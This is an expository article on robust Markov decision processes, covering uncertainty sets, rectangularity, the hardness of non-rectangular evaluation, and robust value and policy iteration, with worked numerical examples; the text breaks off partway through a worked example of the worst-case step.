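# Robust Markov decision processes: total variation, R-contamination and Wasserstein uncertainty sets, and which can be computed

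## What does a robust Markov decision process assume about the dynamics?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker who acts repeatedly in a system that responds partly at random. It dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing a warehouse's stock, and it now underlies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The ordinary model assumes that the probabilities governing the system are known exactly, whereas a robust MDP assumes only that they belong to a known set of candidates. The aim is to find the way of acting that has the best worst-case result over that set.

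### The ordinary model

At each step the system is in some state $s$, and the decision maker picks an action $a$. The system then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the decision maker receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. The function $P$ is called the transition kernel. The process is "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

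A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. We can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the process stops after each step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ gives an average run of ten steps.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. In full generality a policy may use the whole history of states and actions. Its expected discounted reward under a kernel $P$ is

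$$J(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big),$$

and its value function $V^{\pi,P}(s)$ is the same quantity for a process that starts in state $s$.

Most of what follows uses a small example from Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). It has a start state, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad one with probability $1-p$; action 2 swaps the two probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. A stationary policy that picks action 1 with probability $x$ reaches the good state in each round with probability $q = xp+(1-x)(1-p)$, and the value of the start state is $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is about $4.74\,q$.

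For a known kernel, the best achievable value $V^*$ solves the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, under the best action. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator, which turns any guess at the value function into a new one. Applying it to two guesses shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Hence the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates (value iteration) converge to it from any starting point. Choosing a maximising action in each state then gives a stationary, deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. An ordinary MDP therefore never requires a policy with memory or randomness, although a robust MDP may require both.

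### How a good plan for the wrong kernel goes bad

In practice the planner works with a nominal kernel, estimated from data or taken from a simulator. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, calls the assumption of exactly known probabilities prohibitive. This assumption can fail in at least three ways. Frequencies in finite data differ from the true probabilities, and a rare transition may not appear in the data at all. A simulator simplifies the system, and running it for longer does not correct the errors this introduces. The system may also change after the data are collected.

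Suppose we estimate from data that $p$ is 0.6 in the example. The optimal plan is to take action 1 every time, for an expected value of 2.84. If the true $p$ is 0.3, the ranking of the actions reverses, because the plan's expected value is 1.42 and that of always taking action 2 is 3.32.

With more states, an error in one state's transition probabilities can affect the values of other states. For a stationary policy, the value function is a sum over all future steps, $\sum_t \gamma^t L^t r_\pi$, where $L$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy and $r_\pi$ lists the expected one-step rewards. An error in one row of $L$ enters every higher power of the matrix. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet bound the reward lost when a planner computes a policy from estimated probabilities and the system then evolves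 under different ones. They do this by tracking how errors grow as the planner's calculation steps backwards in time.

The plan is wrong, and its estimated value also tends to be too high. Suppose ten actions have the same true value and the planner has a noisy estimate of each. It picks the action with the highest estimate, which is probably too high because the estimates differ only in their errors. This is called the optimizer's curse. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) argues that it is worse in sequential problems than in one-off decisions because the skewed belief persists through the whole planning period. The Bellman equation spreads the error by taking a maximum at every state and using the inflated result to compute the values of the states before it. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor,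 2010) likewise observed that a strategy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected.

### The robust problem as a game against nature

The robust approach replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, the set of transition kernels against which the policy must be safe. (Many papers call it an ambiguity set.) The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P).$$

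The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy $\pi$, its expected discounted reward under the worst kernel in the set. The outer maximum picks the policy with the highest robust value.

This is usually described as a zero-sum game. The decision maker announces a policy, and an adversary called nature, who knows the policy, picks the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ that gives that policy the lowest value. The adversary is a device for obtaining a guarantee and doesn't require a belief that the world is hostile. If the true kernel lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the policy earns at least its robust value, because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value at any member of it.

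Suppose the planner in the example knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The worst case for "always action 1" is $p=0.3$, which gives a value of 1.42, and the worst case for "always action 2" is $p=0.8$, which gives 0.95. A policy that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin each time reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, so it guarantees 2.37, the most that any stationary policy can. The worst kernel thus depends on the policy, and the robust policy is randomised even though a deterministic policy would be optimal under any single known kernel. If $p$ really is 0.6, as estimated, the coin-tossing policy's value is about 0.47 lower than that of the policy optimal for the estimate.

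A Bayesian would instead put a prior distribution on the kernels and maximise the average. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that this is difficult to apply because it requires perfect knowledge of the whole prior. The robust formulation requires only the set of kernels, but it treats a barely plausible kernel in the set the same as a likely one.

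### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

The optimal policy is guaranteed its promised value only if the true kernel lies in the set. If the planner had chosen a range for $p$ of 0.55 to 0.8, the best policy would be "always action 1" with a promised value of 2.61, but it would achieve only 1.42 if the true $p$ were 0.3. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) built the set from an observed history as a confidence region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability $1-\beta$. The optimal policy for such a set achieves its promised value with at least that probability. Increasing the set's radius makes it more likely to contain the true kernel but lowers the robust value. All the kernels in the set share the same states and actions, so even a very large set cannot account for a breakdown that the modeller never listed as a state.

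A set defined by closeness to a nominal kernel also requires that someone know that kernel or be able to sample from it. Grand-Clément describes the simplest construction, which takes the observed frequency of each transition and allows an error around it that depends on the number of observations. If nobody has ever tried an action in a given state, there is no observed frequency. Without outside knowledge, the only defensible set for that state and action is every possible distribution, and nature will then send the process directly to the worst state. Some models don't need a nominal kernel, because a planner can set bounds on the probabilities directly, for instance from an expert's judgement.

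The model assumes that the rewards are known. If they are wrong, the robust value is a guarantee about the wrong quantity, even when the set of kernels is right. This is probably the easiest of the four assumptions to relax. With the kernel fixed, the return is linear in the rewards, because it weights each reward by the discounted time the policy spends in that state and action. Grand-Clément shows that a stationary policy is then still optimal for any closed and bounded set of rewards, though it may have to randomise. For example, if there is a single state and two actions, and it is unknown which action gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, tossing a fair coin again gives the best worst-case return.

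In an ordinary MDP, one can replace a reward that depends on the next state with its average over next states. In a robust MDP this is not valid in general, even when the rewards are known, because nature controls the probabilities in that average. A kernel that makes a bad next state more likely can lower the immediate reward as well as the future value.

Finally, a robust Markov decision process assumes that the decision maker observes the state. Someone who sees only a noisy signal of the state cannot follow a policy that maps states to actions. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Probabilistic Observation of States*, treated that case as a separate model. It is harder even with a known kernel, because the decision maker has to act on a belief about the current state. Uncertainty about the kernel adds further difficulty because updating the belief requires the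 kernel, so nature's choice of kernel affects both how the system moves and what the decision maker can infer about the state.

### A kernel fixed once, or one that changes

The max-min formula does not specify whether nature picks a kernel once, before the first step, or may pick a new one from the set at every step. The example shows that this difference can matter a lot. Let $p$ be either 0 or 1, so that one action always leads to the good state and the other never does.

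If nature must choose $p$ once and keep it, the decision maker can learn from the first round. It can toss a coin to choose the first action, see where that leads, and from then on take whichever action leads to the good state. With $\gamma=0.9$ this guarantees a value of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best stationary policy, so the optimal policy needs memory. If nature may choose $p$ afresh in every round, the first observation gives no information about the next one, and the best guarantee is 2.37, which the stationary coin-tossing policy already achieves. If nature also sees the action before it chooses, it can force a move to the bad state in every round, and the value is zero. Ou and Bi describe these last two adversaries as a nature that commits before it sees the action and a nature that reacts to it.

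Nilim and El Ghaoui pointed out that a fixed kernel is the natural assumption for statistics, since it is far easier to build a confidence set for a kernel that doesn't change. But the resulting game seemed hard to them, whereas a form of dynamic programming solves the game with a time-varying kernel. As a compromise, they built the set as if the kernel were fixed and then solved the time-varying problem. With rewards, this is conservative because giving nature more freedom can lower the value but not raise it, so the computed value is a lower bound on the value of the fixed-kernel problem.

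The bound is often exact. Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the two problems have the same value over an infinite discounted horizon if nature's choice at each state and action is independent of its choices elsewhere (rectangularity). Over a finite horizon, the gap shrinks geometrically at rate $\gamma$ as the horizon grows. Under rectangularity, a robust policy also covers a drifting system, as long as the system's kernel stays in the set. If the kernel is in fact fixed, however, the robust formulation does not account for what a policy could learn along the way.

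### Where the framework came from

Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, posed the max-min problem, a Bayesian version, and an optimistic max-max version that assumes the most favorable transition probabilities allowed. They solved the max-min and max-max versions by variants of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and used the results as lower and upper bounds for the Bayesian version. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the possible distributions at each state and action by a finite number of linear inequalities. They thought this well suited to both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood.

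In *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, Givan, Leach and Dean (1997) narrowed the model to an interval for each transition probability and reward. One use they gave for it was to group similar states together, with the intervals covering the differences between them. The 2000 journal version presents these interval models as an efficiently solvable special case of earlier imprecise models.

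Nilim and El Ghaoui objected that general sets defined by linear inequalities add a significant computational burden, and that intervals in particular may represent statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. The modern theory dates from 2005, when two independent lines of work were published in journals. Iyengar's 2002 report, *Robust dynamic programming*, had attached a set of distributions to each state and action and proved that, under rectangularity, the main results for ordinary dynamic programming carry over; the journal version is Iyengar (2005). Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed a similar formulation. Their earlier conference paper had already defined its sets using likelihood and relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

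Much of the later work keeps this structure but changes the measure of departure from the nominal kernel. Under an R-contamination set, the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-R$, and nature chooses its distribution freely with probability $R$. A total variation set lets nature move up to $\rho$ of probability from some next states to any others, regardless of distance. A Wasserstein set also lets nature move probability between states but limits the average distance of the move to $\rho$, so moving a lot of probability to a nearby state may use no more of this limit than moving a little to a distant one.

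## Why must the uncertainty be independent across states?

Contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets each limit which next-state distributions are possible at one state and action. The planner must also decide whether the distribution chosen at one state and action restricts the choices at others. Rectangularity assumes that it doesn't, which makes the robust problem solvable by dynamic programming. But this assumption can also make the worst case unrealistically bad, because it allows the worst distribution to occur in every state at once.

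### Two degrees of independence

Write $P_s$ for the part of a kernel that governs state $s$, which consists of one next-state distribution for each action. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over states,

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_s$ contains the allowed versions of $P_s$. Nature then picks from $\mathcal{P}_s$ in each state, whatever it picks in the others. A set is sa-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs,

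$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is a set of next-state distributions. Nature then also picks separately for each action. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse is false.

An uncertainty set is s-rectangular exactly when it contains every kernel formed by copying some states' transition probabilities from one kernel in the set and the remaining states' from another. The example with the good and bad states is s-rectangular, because the unknown $p$ affects only the transitions out of the start state. It is not sa-rectangular, because a single $p$ fixes the probabilities for both actions.

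One example of an sa-rectangular set allows every distribution within some distance of the nominal one, with a separate radius for each state and action. A set defined by a single cap on the total error over all states is neither sa- nor s-rectangular, because a large error in one state leaves less room for error in the others. The early theory covered sa-rectangular sets, and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended it to s-rectangular ones.

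### From one global minimum to many local ones

To find the robust value of a fixed stationary policy $\pi$, we minimise $J(\pi,P)$ over whole kernels. This looks difficult because the effect of changing one state's transition probabilities depends on those of all the other states. Under s-rectangularity, we can get around this dependence in four steps, assuming the uncertainty set is compact (closed and bounded) so that the minima exist.

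1. Guess a value function $v$ and let nature minimise separately in each state:

$$(T^\pi v)(s)=\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big).$$

With $v$ held fixed, the expression inside the minimum is linear in $P_s$.

2. Like the ordinary Bellman operator, $T^\pi$ has exactly one fixed point, $v^\pi$, and repeated updates converge to it.

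3. No kernel in the set can give the policy a value below $v^\pi$ in any state. For a kernel $P$ in the set, the value function $V^{\pi,P}$ solves the same equation with $P$ in place of the minimum, so applying $T^\pi$ to it can only lower it. Repeated applications keep lowering it, or leave it unchanged, and converge to $v^\pi$.

4. Some kernel in the set attains $v^\pi$. In each state, take a $P_s$ that achieves the minimum when $v=v^\pi$, and assemble these choices into one kernel $P^*$. Because the set is a product, $P^*$ belongs to it. Both $V^{\pi,P^*}$ and $v^\pi$ solve the Bellman equation for $P^*$, which has only one solution, so they are equal.

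Only the fourth step uses rectangularity. The resulting kernel is the worst one from every starting state at once. Grand-Clément describes the calculation as an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision maker, its action in state $s$ is an element of $\mathcal{P}_s$, and its reward is the negative of ours. In an ordinary MDP, the planner may choose an action in one state without regard to its choices in other states, and rectangularity gives nature the same freedom.

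A small example shows how the fourth step can fail. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clement, 2018) considers two states with one action, where the next-state distribution is unknown but is the same from both states. Let $q$ be the probability that the next state is state 1, and suppose the process earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. The local minimisation sets $q=0$ in state 1 and $q=1$ in state 2, so the process always moves and earns nothing, but this is impossible because $q$ must be the same in both states. With $\gamma=0.9$ and either starting state equally likely, the true worst case is $q=1/2$, with a value of 5. Zero is still a valid lower bound, but it is too loose to be useful to the planner.

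To find the best policy, we maximise over the action probabilities in each state before nature minimises. This gives the robust Bellman equation for s-rectangular sets:

$$v^*(s)=\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\big).$$

Under sa-rectangularity each term of the sum over actions involves its own distribution, so we can minimise the terms one by one. The right-hand side then becomes a weighted average of one number per action, and putting all the weight on the largest number maximises it:

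$$v^*(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v^*(s')\big).$$

The uncertainty set appears in the equation only in the inner minimum, which is the worst-case step, so the amount of computation that step takes largely determines which sets are practical.

### Which policies are enough

Under sa-rectangularity, some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal, as in an ordinary MDP. For a given value function, the worst-case distribution for each action doesn't depend on how often the policy takes that action, so the planner gains nothing by randomising. This holds even if the uncertainty set isn't convex.

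Under s-rectangularity the planner may have to randomise, but if the uncertainty set is compact and convex, a stationary policy is optimal even among policies that use the whole history. The proof treats each state as a zero-sum game. The one-step objective in the robust Bellman equation is linear in each player's choice, so a minimax theorem applies to it. The usual minimax theorems do not apply directly to the full return, which is not both concave in the policy and convex in the kernel. Solving the one-step games gives a policy $\pi^*$ and a kernel $P^*$ that are best responses to each other. Against $P^*$ the planner faces an ordinary MDP in which $\pi^*$ is optimal, so using the history cannot improve on it.

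The example with $p$ equal to either 0 or 1 is s-rectangular but not convex, which is why a policy with memory could beat every stationary one. If nature may choose any $p$ from 0 to 1, it can choose $p=1/2$. The two actions then have identical effects, so there is nothing to learn and every policy, with or without memory, earns 2.37.

Grand-Clément also shows that if $d$ numbers describe the uncertainty in a state, an optimal policy needs to mix at most $d+1$ actions there. The example has one unknown number, $p$, and its optimal policy mixes two actions. The mixing probabilities can be irrational. In another of his examples, with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 1/2, the optimal policy must take one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73. An ordinary MDP with rational data never requires irrational probabilities. This hardly matters in practice because the algorithms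 are approximate anyway.

Without rectangularity, the best action in a state can depend on where the process might have started. Grand-Clément shows this with a one-step problem in which the same unknown $p$, between 0 and 1, affects two states. In state A, action 1 has expected reward $1-p$ and action 2 has reward $-1$. In state B, action 1 has reward 0 and action 2 has expected reward $2p-1$. A planner who is certain to start in B should take action 1, since action 2 has expected reward $-1$ in the worst case, $p=0$.

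Now suppose the start is equally likely to be A or B. A high $p$ is worse for the planner in A and a low $p$ is worse in B, so the same $p$ cannot be worst in both. The planner can therefore guarantee 0.25 by taking action 1 in A and tossing a coin in B, compared with 0 for taking action 1 in both states. No single policy is best for both starting conditions. Grand-Clément's notes also include a converse, that with at least two states and two actions, s-rectangular sets are the only compact convex sets for which, whatever the rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution.

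### What independence across actions can cost

We can also use the example to compare the two forms of rectangularity. Action 1 leads from the start state $s_0$ to the good state $G$ with probability $p$, and action 2 leads there with probability $1-p$. Otherwise, the next state is the bad state $B$.

Suppose first that one $p$ in $[0,1]$ governs both actions. The planner's best choice is again to toss a fair coin, which reaches $G$ half the time whatever $p$ is. State $G$ is worth exactly 1 more than $B$, since the two have the same future, so the robust Bellman equation at the start is

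$$v^*(s_0)=\gamma\big(\gamma v^*(s_0)+\tfrac12\big),\qquad v^*(s_0)=\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma^2)}=\frac{0.45}{0.19}\approx 2.37$$

for $\gamma=0.9$.

Now let nature pick a separate value of $p$ for each action. It picks 0 for action 1 and 1 for action 2, so both actions lead to $B$ with certainty. The equation becomes $v^*(s_0)=\gamma^2v^*(s_0)$, and the value is 0 for every policy. The coin toss was valuable because any $p$ that harmed one action helped the other, but sa-rectangularity lets nature harm both at once.

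The loss is smaller when the range is narrower. If $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the planner can still guarantee 2.37 when both actions share the same $p$. If each action has its own value of $p$, action 1 reaches $G$ with probability at least 0.3 and action 2 with probability at least 0.2. The best policy then always takes action 1 and guarantees 1.42.

Whether that loss is justified depends on where the errors come from. If the planner estimated the two actions' effects from separate experiments, the data give no reason to link the errors, and a set that forced them to offset each other would overstate the worst-case return. If the same unknown quantity determines both effects, as in the example, the sa-rectangular set includes kernels that the planner knows are impossible.

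### Without rectangularity, even one policy can be hard to evaluate

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that computing the robust value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard for general polyhedral sets, which are sets defined by linear inequalities. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

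Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from work by Goh and co-workers. It starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether a directed graph with $n$ nodes has a route along its arrows that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. We turn this into a robust evaluation problem as follows.

- Each node becomes a state with only one action, so there is only one policy.
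- The process starts in the state $s_0$, which pays 1 on each visit, while all other states pay 0.
- Nature may choose any transition matrix that moves only along the arrows and whose columns, like its rows, each sum to 1.

These constraints are linear, but the column sums tie together the transitions out of different states, so the set is not rectangular.

Nature wants to keep the process away from $s_0$ for as long as possible. The column sums prevent it from doing so forever, because they make the process spend equal time, in the long run, in all the states it can reach from $s_0$. There are at most $n$ of these, so the average time $\tau$ between visits to $s_0$ is at most $n$. The function $\gamma^\tau$ is convex in $\tau$, so a return time that varies around its average gives a higher expected discount factor than a constant one. Hence

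$$J(P)=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}(\gamma^\tau)}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}.$$

Nature attains this bound only if every return takes exactly $n$ steps. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, nature can attain the bound by following it. Conversely, suppose nature attains the bound with some matrix, possibly one with random transitions. The matrix's rows and columns all sum to 1, so it is a mixture of permutations, each of which gives every state a single successor. If one of these permutations returned to $s_0$ in fewer than $n$ steps, the mixture would sometimes do so too. Each permutation must therefore be a Hamiltonian cycle, so the graph has one. For a graph with five nodes and $\gamma=0.9$, the robust value is about 2.44 if there is such a cycle and higher otherwise. A fast method for computing robust values over arbitrary polyhedral sets could therefore be used to determine whether a graph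 has a Hamiltonian cycle.

If we drop the column constraint, each row can be chosen independently and the set is s-rectangular. Nature then faces an ordinary MDP in which it tries to keep the process away from $s_0$. The planner has no decision to make in this problem, so the hardness comes from the links between states. The hardness result is about polyhedral sets in general, so some particular non-rectangular sets may still be easy.

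### Are rectangular sets too conservative?

Goyal and Grand-Clement object that transition probabilities in different states often depend on the same underlying factors. For example, if a treatment works less well than doctors estimated, it may do so for patients in many states of health. A rectangular set does not account for this dependence. Even when the errors are independent, the set includes kernels in which every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount in the most harmful direction, which is very unlikely when there are many states.

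Their alternative is a factor model. Each next-state distribution is a weighted average of $m$ factors,

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i(s,a)\,w_i,$$

where the weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, non-negative and sum to 1, and each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain probability distribution over next states. An error in one factor then affects every state and action that gives it positive weight. Goh and co-workers had used this kind of model to compare the worst-case costs of screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

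The factor form alone does not make the problem easier. With one factor for each state-action pair it can represent any uncertainty set, including those for which evaluation is NP-hard. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore assume that nature chooses each factor independently from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$, which they call r-rectangularity. Nature's problem then becomes an MDP with one state per factor. If $\beta_i$ is the worst-case value of drawing the next state from factor $i$, then

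$$\beta_i=\min_{w\in\mathcal{W}_i}\sum_s w(s)\Big(r_\pi(s)+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_j u_j(s,a)\,\beta_j\Big),$$

where $r_\pi(s)$ is the policy's expected immediate reward in state $s$. Goyal and Grand-Clement proved that repeated updates evaluate a policy efficiently, and that some stationary, deterministic policy is optimal. Their rewards depend on the current state and action but not on the next state.

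That restriction on the rewards is essential. In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that rectangular sets are the only compact convex sets for which the local minimisation gives the correct worst-case value for every stationary policy, starting distribution, discount factor and reward function, including rewards that depend on the next state. Minimising state by state is correct exactly when the set is s-rectangular, and minimising separately for each state and action is correct exactly when it is sa-rectangular.

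Their proof relies on a property they call simultaneous solvability, which means that for any choice of a linear objective for each state's transition probabilities, a single kernel in the set minimises all the objectives at once. This property is necessary because, when $\gamma=0$ and the policy chooses uniformly among the actions, the rewards $r(s,a,s')$ can produce any linear objectives, and the local minimisation is correct from every start only if one kernel attains all the minima. A compact convex set with this property must contain every combination of its states' allowed transition probabilities, so it is a product. Some non-convex sets have the property without being products, but these exceptions are trivial. For instance, adding the centre point to the four corners of a square destroys the product structure without changing the minimum of any linear function.

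When rewards do not depend on the next state, nature aims in every state to move the process towards next states with low values, and it ranks them by the same value function. The worst choice of a factor $w_i$ is therefore the same wherever that factor appears, so sharing it does not restrict nature. In the two-state case above, suppose that state 1 gives a reward of 1 per visit instead of rewarding the process for staying put. Nature then chooses $q=0$ from both states, so requiring a single $q$ does not change the worst case.

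This considerably weakens the case for factor models. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that, with such rewards, an r-rectangular set gives every stationary policy the same robust value as the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it, so the best robust value is also the same. They found several new non-rectangular sets that dynamic programming can handle under this restriction, including some in which the weights vary as well as the factors, but these are also equivalent to rectangular sets.

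In two numerical examples, Goyal and Grand-Clement found that the policy computed from a factor set performed better than one computed from an s-rectangular set, both under the nominal kernel and empirically. Given the later equivalence, the links between states cannot explain that advantage, so the factor set must have allowed less variation within individual states than the s-rectangular set did. A factor model may still be a good way to choose the size of each local set.

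To benefit from links between states, a planner generally has to give up the ordinary robust Bellman equation, for example by enlarging the state. Grand-Clément and colleagues describe a finite-horizon model by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, called k-rectangularity, in which fixing the transitions of some states leaves at most $k$ possibilities for the others. An optimal policy may need memory, but the planner can compute it efficiently by adding to the state a record of what nature has already revealed.

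Another approach sets one limit on the whole kernel's departure from the nominal kernel, measured by an $L_p$ norm. Suppose the limit is $\rho$ in the $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes) and nature spreads its changes equally over 100 states. It can then change each state's transition probabilities by only $\rho/10$, whereas the smallest rectangular set containing all the allowed kernels lets it change every state's by the full $\rho$ at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues cite work by Kumar and co-workers (2025) on such non-rectangular sets as an example of algorithms that exploit a set's particular structure. They argue that future work should look for more sets that are tractable without dynamic programming. S- and sa-rectangular sets are still by far the most widely used.

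## How is the worst case computed, and what does it cost?

Value iteration and policy iteration, the two standard algorithms for ordinary MDPs, also work for sa-rectangular sets given a routine for the worst-case step. Their running time depends mainly on how often they call the routine and how long each call takes.

### Robust value iteration

Let $S$ be the number of states and $K$ the number of state-action pairs. The algorithm works as follows.

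1. Start with any value function $v_0$, such as zero everywhere.
2. For every state-action pair, solve the worst-case step with the current values:

$$q_k(s,a)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big(r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_k(s')\big).$$

3. Set $v_{k+1}(s)=\max_a q_k(s,a)$, and go back to step 2 until the values barely change.

Write $T$ for the robust Bellman operator, so that $v_{k+1}=Tv_k$. The iteration converges because $T$ is a $\gamma$-contraction: like the ordinary Bellman operator, it shrinks the largest gap between any two value functions $u$ and $v$ to at most $\gamma$ times its size. To see why, fix a state and an action, and let $p$ be a distribution that attains the minimum for $v$. Nature could also use $p$ against $u$, so the minimum for $u$ is no higher than the result of doing so. The rewards cancel in the difference, and we get

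$$\min(\text{for }u)-\min(\text{for }v)\;\le\;\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big(u(s')-v(s')\big)\;\le\;\gamma\,\|u-v\|_\infty,$$

where $\|u-v\|_\infty$ is the largest gap in any state. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ gives the same bound in the other direction. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, because if no action's number changes by more than some amount, neither does the largest of them. The argument doesn't use the shape or radius of the set, so contamination, total variation and Wasserstein sets all have this rate of convergence.

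Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal robust value is then at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, and after $k$ sweeps from zero the error is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. Setting this equal to $\varepsilon$ and using $\log(1/\gamma)\ge 1-\gamma$, we find that

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

sweeps are enough. The exact count for $\varepsilon=0.01$ is 66 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ and 917 at $\gamma=0.99$. Each sweep solves $K$ worst-case steps, so a problem with 1,000 states and ten actions in each needs 660,000 of them at $\gamma=0.9$. In an ordinary MDP each would be a weighted sum of at most 1,000 terms, but here each is an optimisation problem over distributions on 1,000 states.

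If the computed values are within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the policy that takes the best action for them can lose more than $\varepsilon$, but its robust value is within $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. At $\gamma=0.9$ this bound is $18\varepsilon$, so values accurate to 0.01 guarantee only that the policy's robust value is within 0.18 of the optimum.

### Robust policy iteration

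Policy iteration keeps a deterministic policy and improves it until no improvement is left.

1. Compute the robust value $v^\pi$ of the current policy exactly.
2. Solve the worst-case step for all $K$ state-action pairs with $v^\pi$ as the next-state values.
3. In each state, switch to the action with the highest result. Stop if no action improves on $v^\pi$.

When it stops, $v^\pi$ solves the robust Bellman equation, so the answer is exact. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, bound the number of updates by an argument Ye had earlier used for ordinary MDPs. Define the gap of an action as the robust value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards, and let $g>0$ be the largest gap among the actions in the current policy. The policy loses at most $g$ at each step, so its total loss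 is at most $g/(1-\gamma)$. Each update multiplies the loss by at most $\gamma$. Let $T_\gamma$ be the smallest $k$ with $\gamma^k<(1-\gamma)/2$. After $T_\gamma$ updates, the loss stays below $g/2$. Any policy that uses the action with gap $g$ loses at least $g$, so the algorithm never uses that action again. Since every state has at least one action with a gap of zero, at most $K-S$ actions can be discarded this way, and the algorithm stops after at most $(K-S)\,T_\gamma$ updates.

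At $\gamma=0.9$, $T_\gamma$ is 29, and the bound for 1,000 states with ten actions each is 261,000 updates. Policy iteration usually stops far sooner.

Evaluating the policy in step 1 is harder than in an ordinary MDP, where it means solving $S$ linear equations. Here nature's problem is also an MDP, so Zhong and Ye run policy iteration inside policy iteration. They fix a kernel, solve the linear equations for its values, replace each state's distribution with the one that is worst for those values, and repeat until no replacement lowers any value. Each round takes about $S^3$ operations for the equations plus $S$ worst-case steps.

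Evaluating a policy exactly takes more work than a sweep of value iteration, but policy iteration can still be more efficient overall. Suilen and Pérez compared the two approaches on bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an MDP behave in their rewards and transitions. They proved that such a metric is the robust value of an RMDP whose states are pairs of the original states, with nature choosing how to match up the two next-state distributions. The standard method for computing the metric is then the same as robust value iteration, and robust policy iteration was more efficient in their experiments. The experiments cover one special family of problems, and the result may differ where the worst-case step has a simple formula.

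### The worst-case step and its dual form

In a small example of this step, four possible next states lie on a line, and the current value function gives each a value. Actions A and B have the same immediate reward, so only the expected next-state value matters.

| Position of next state | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 6 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Nominal probability under A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
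| Nominal probability under B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the nominal kernel, action A has expected value $0.7\times 10+0.2\times 6+0.1\times 0=8.2$ and action B has expected value 8.1, so an ordinary planner chooses A. A robust planner replaces each value with the lowest expected value over the uncertainty set around that action's transition probabilities.

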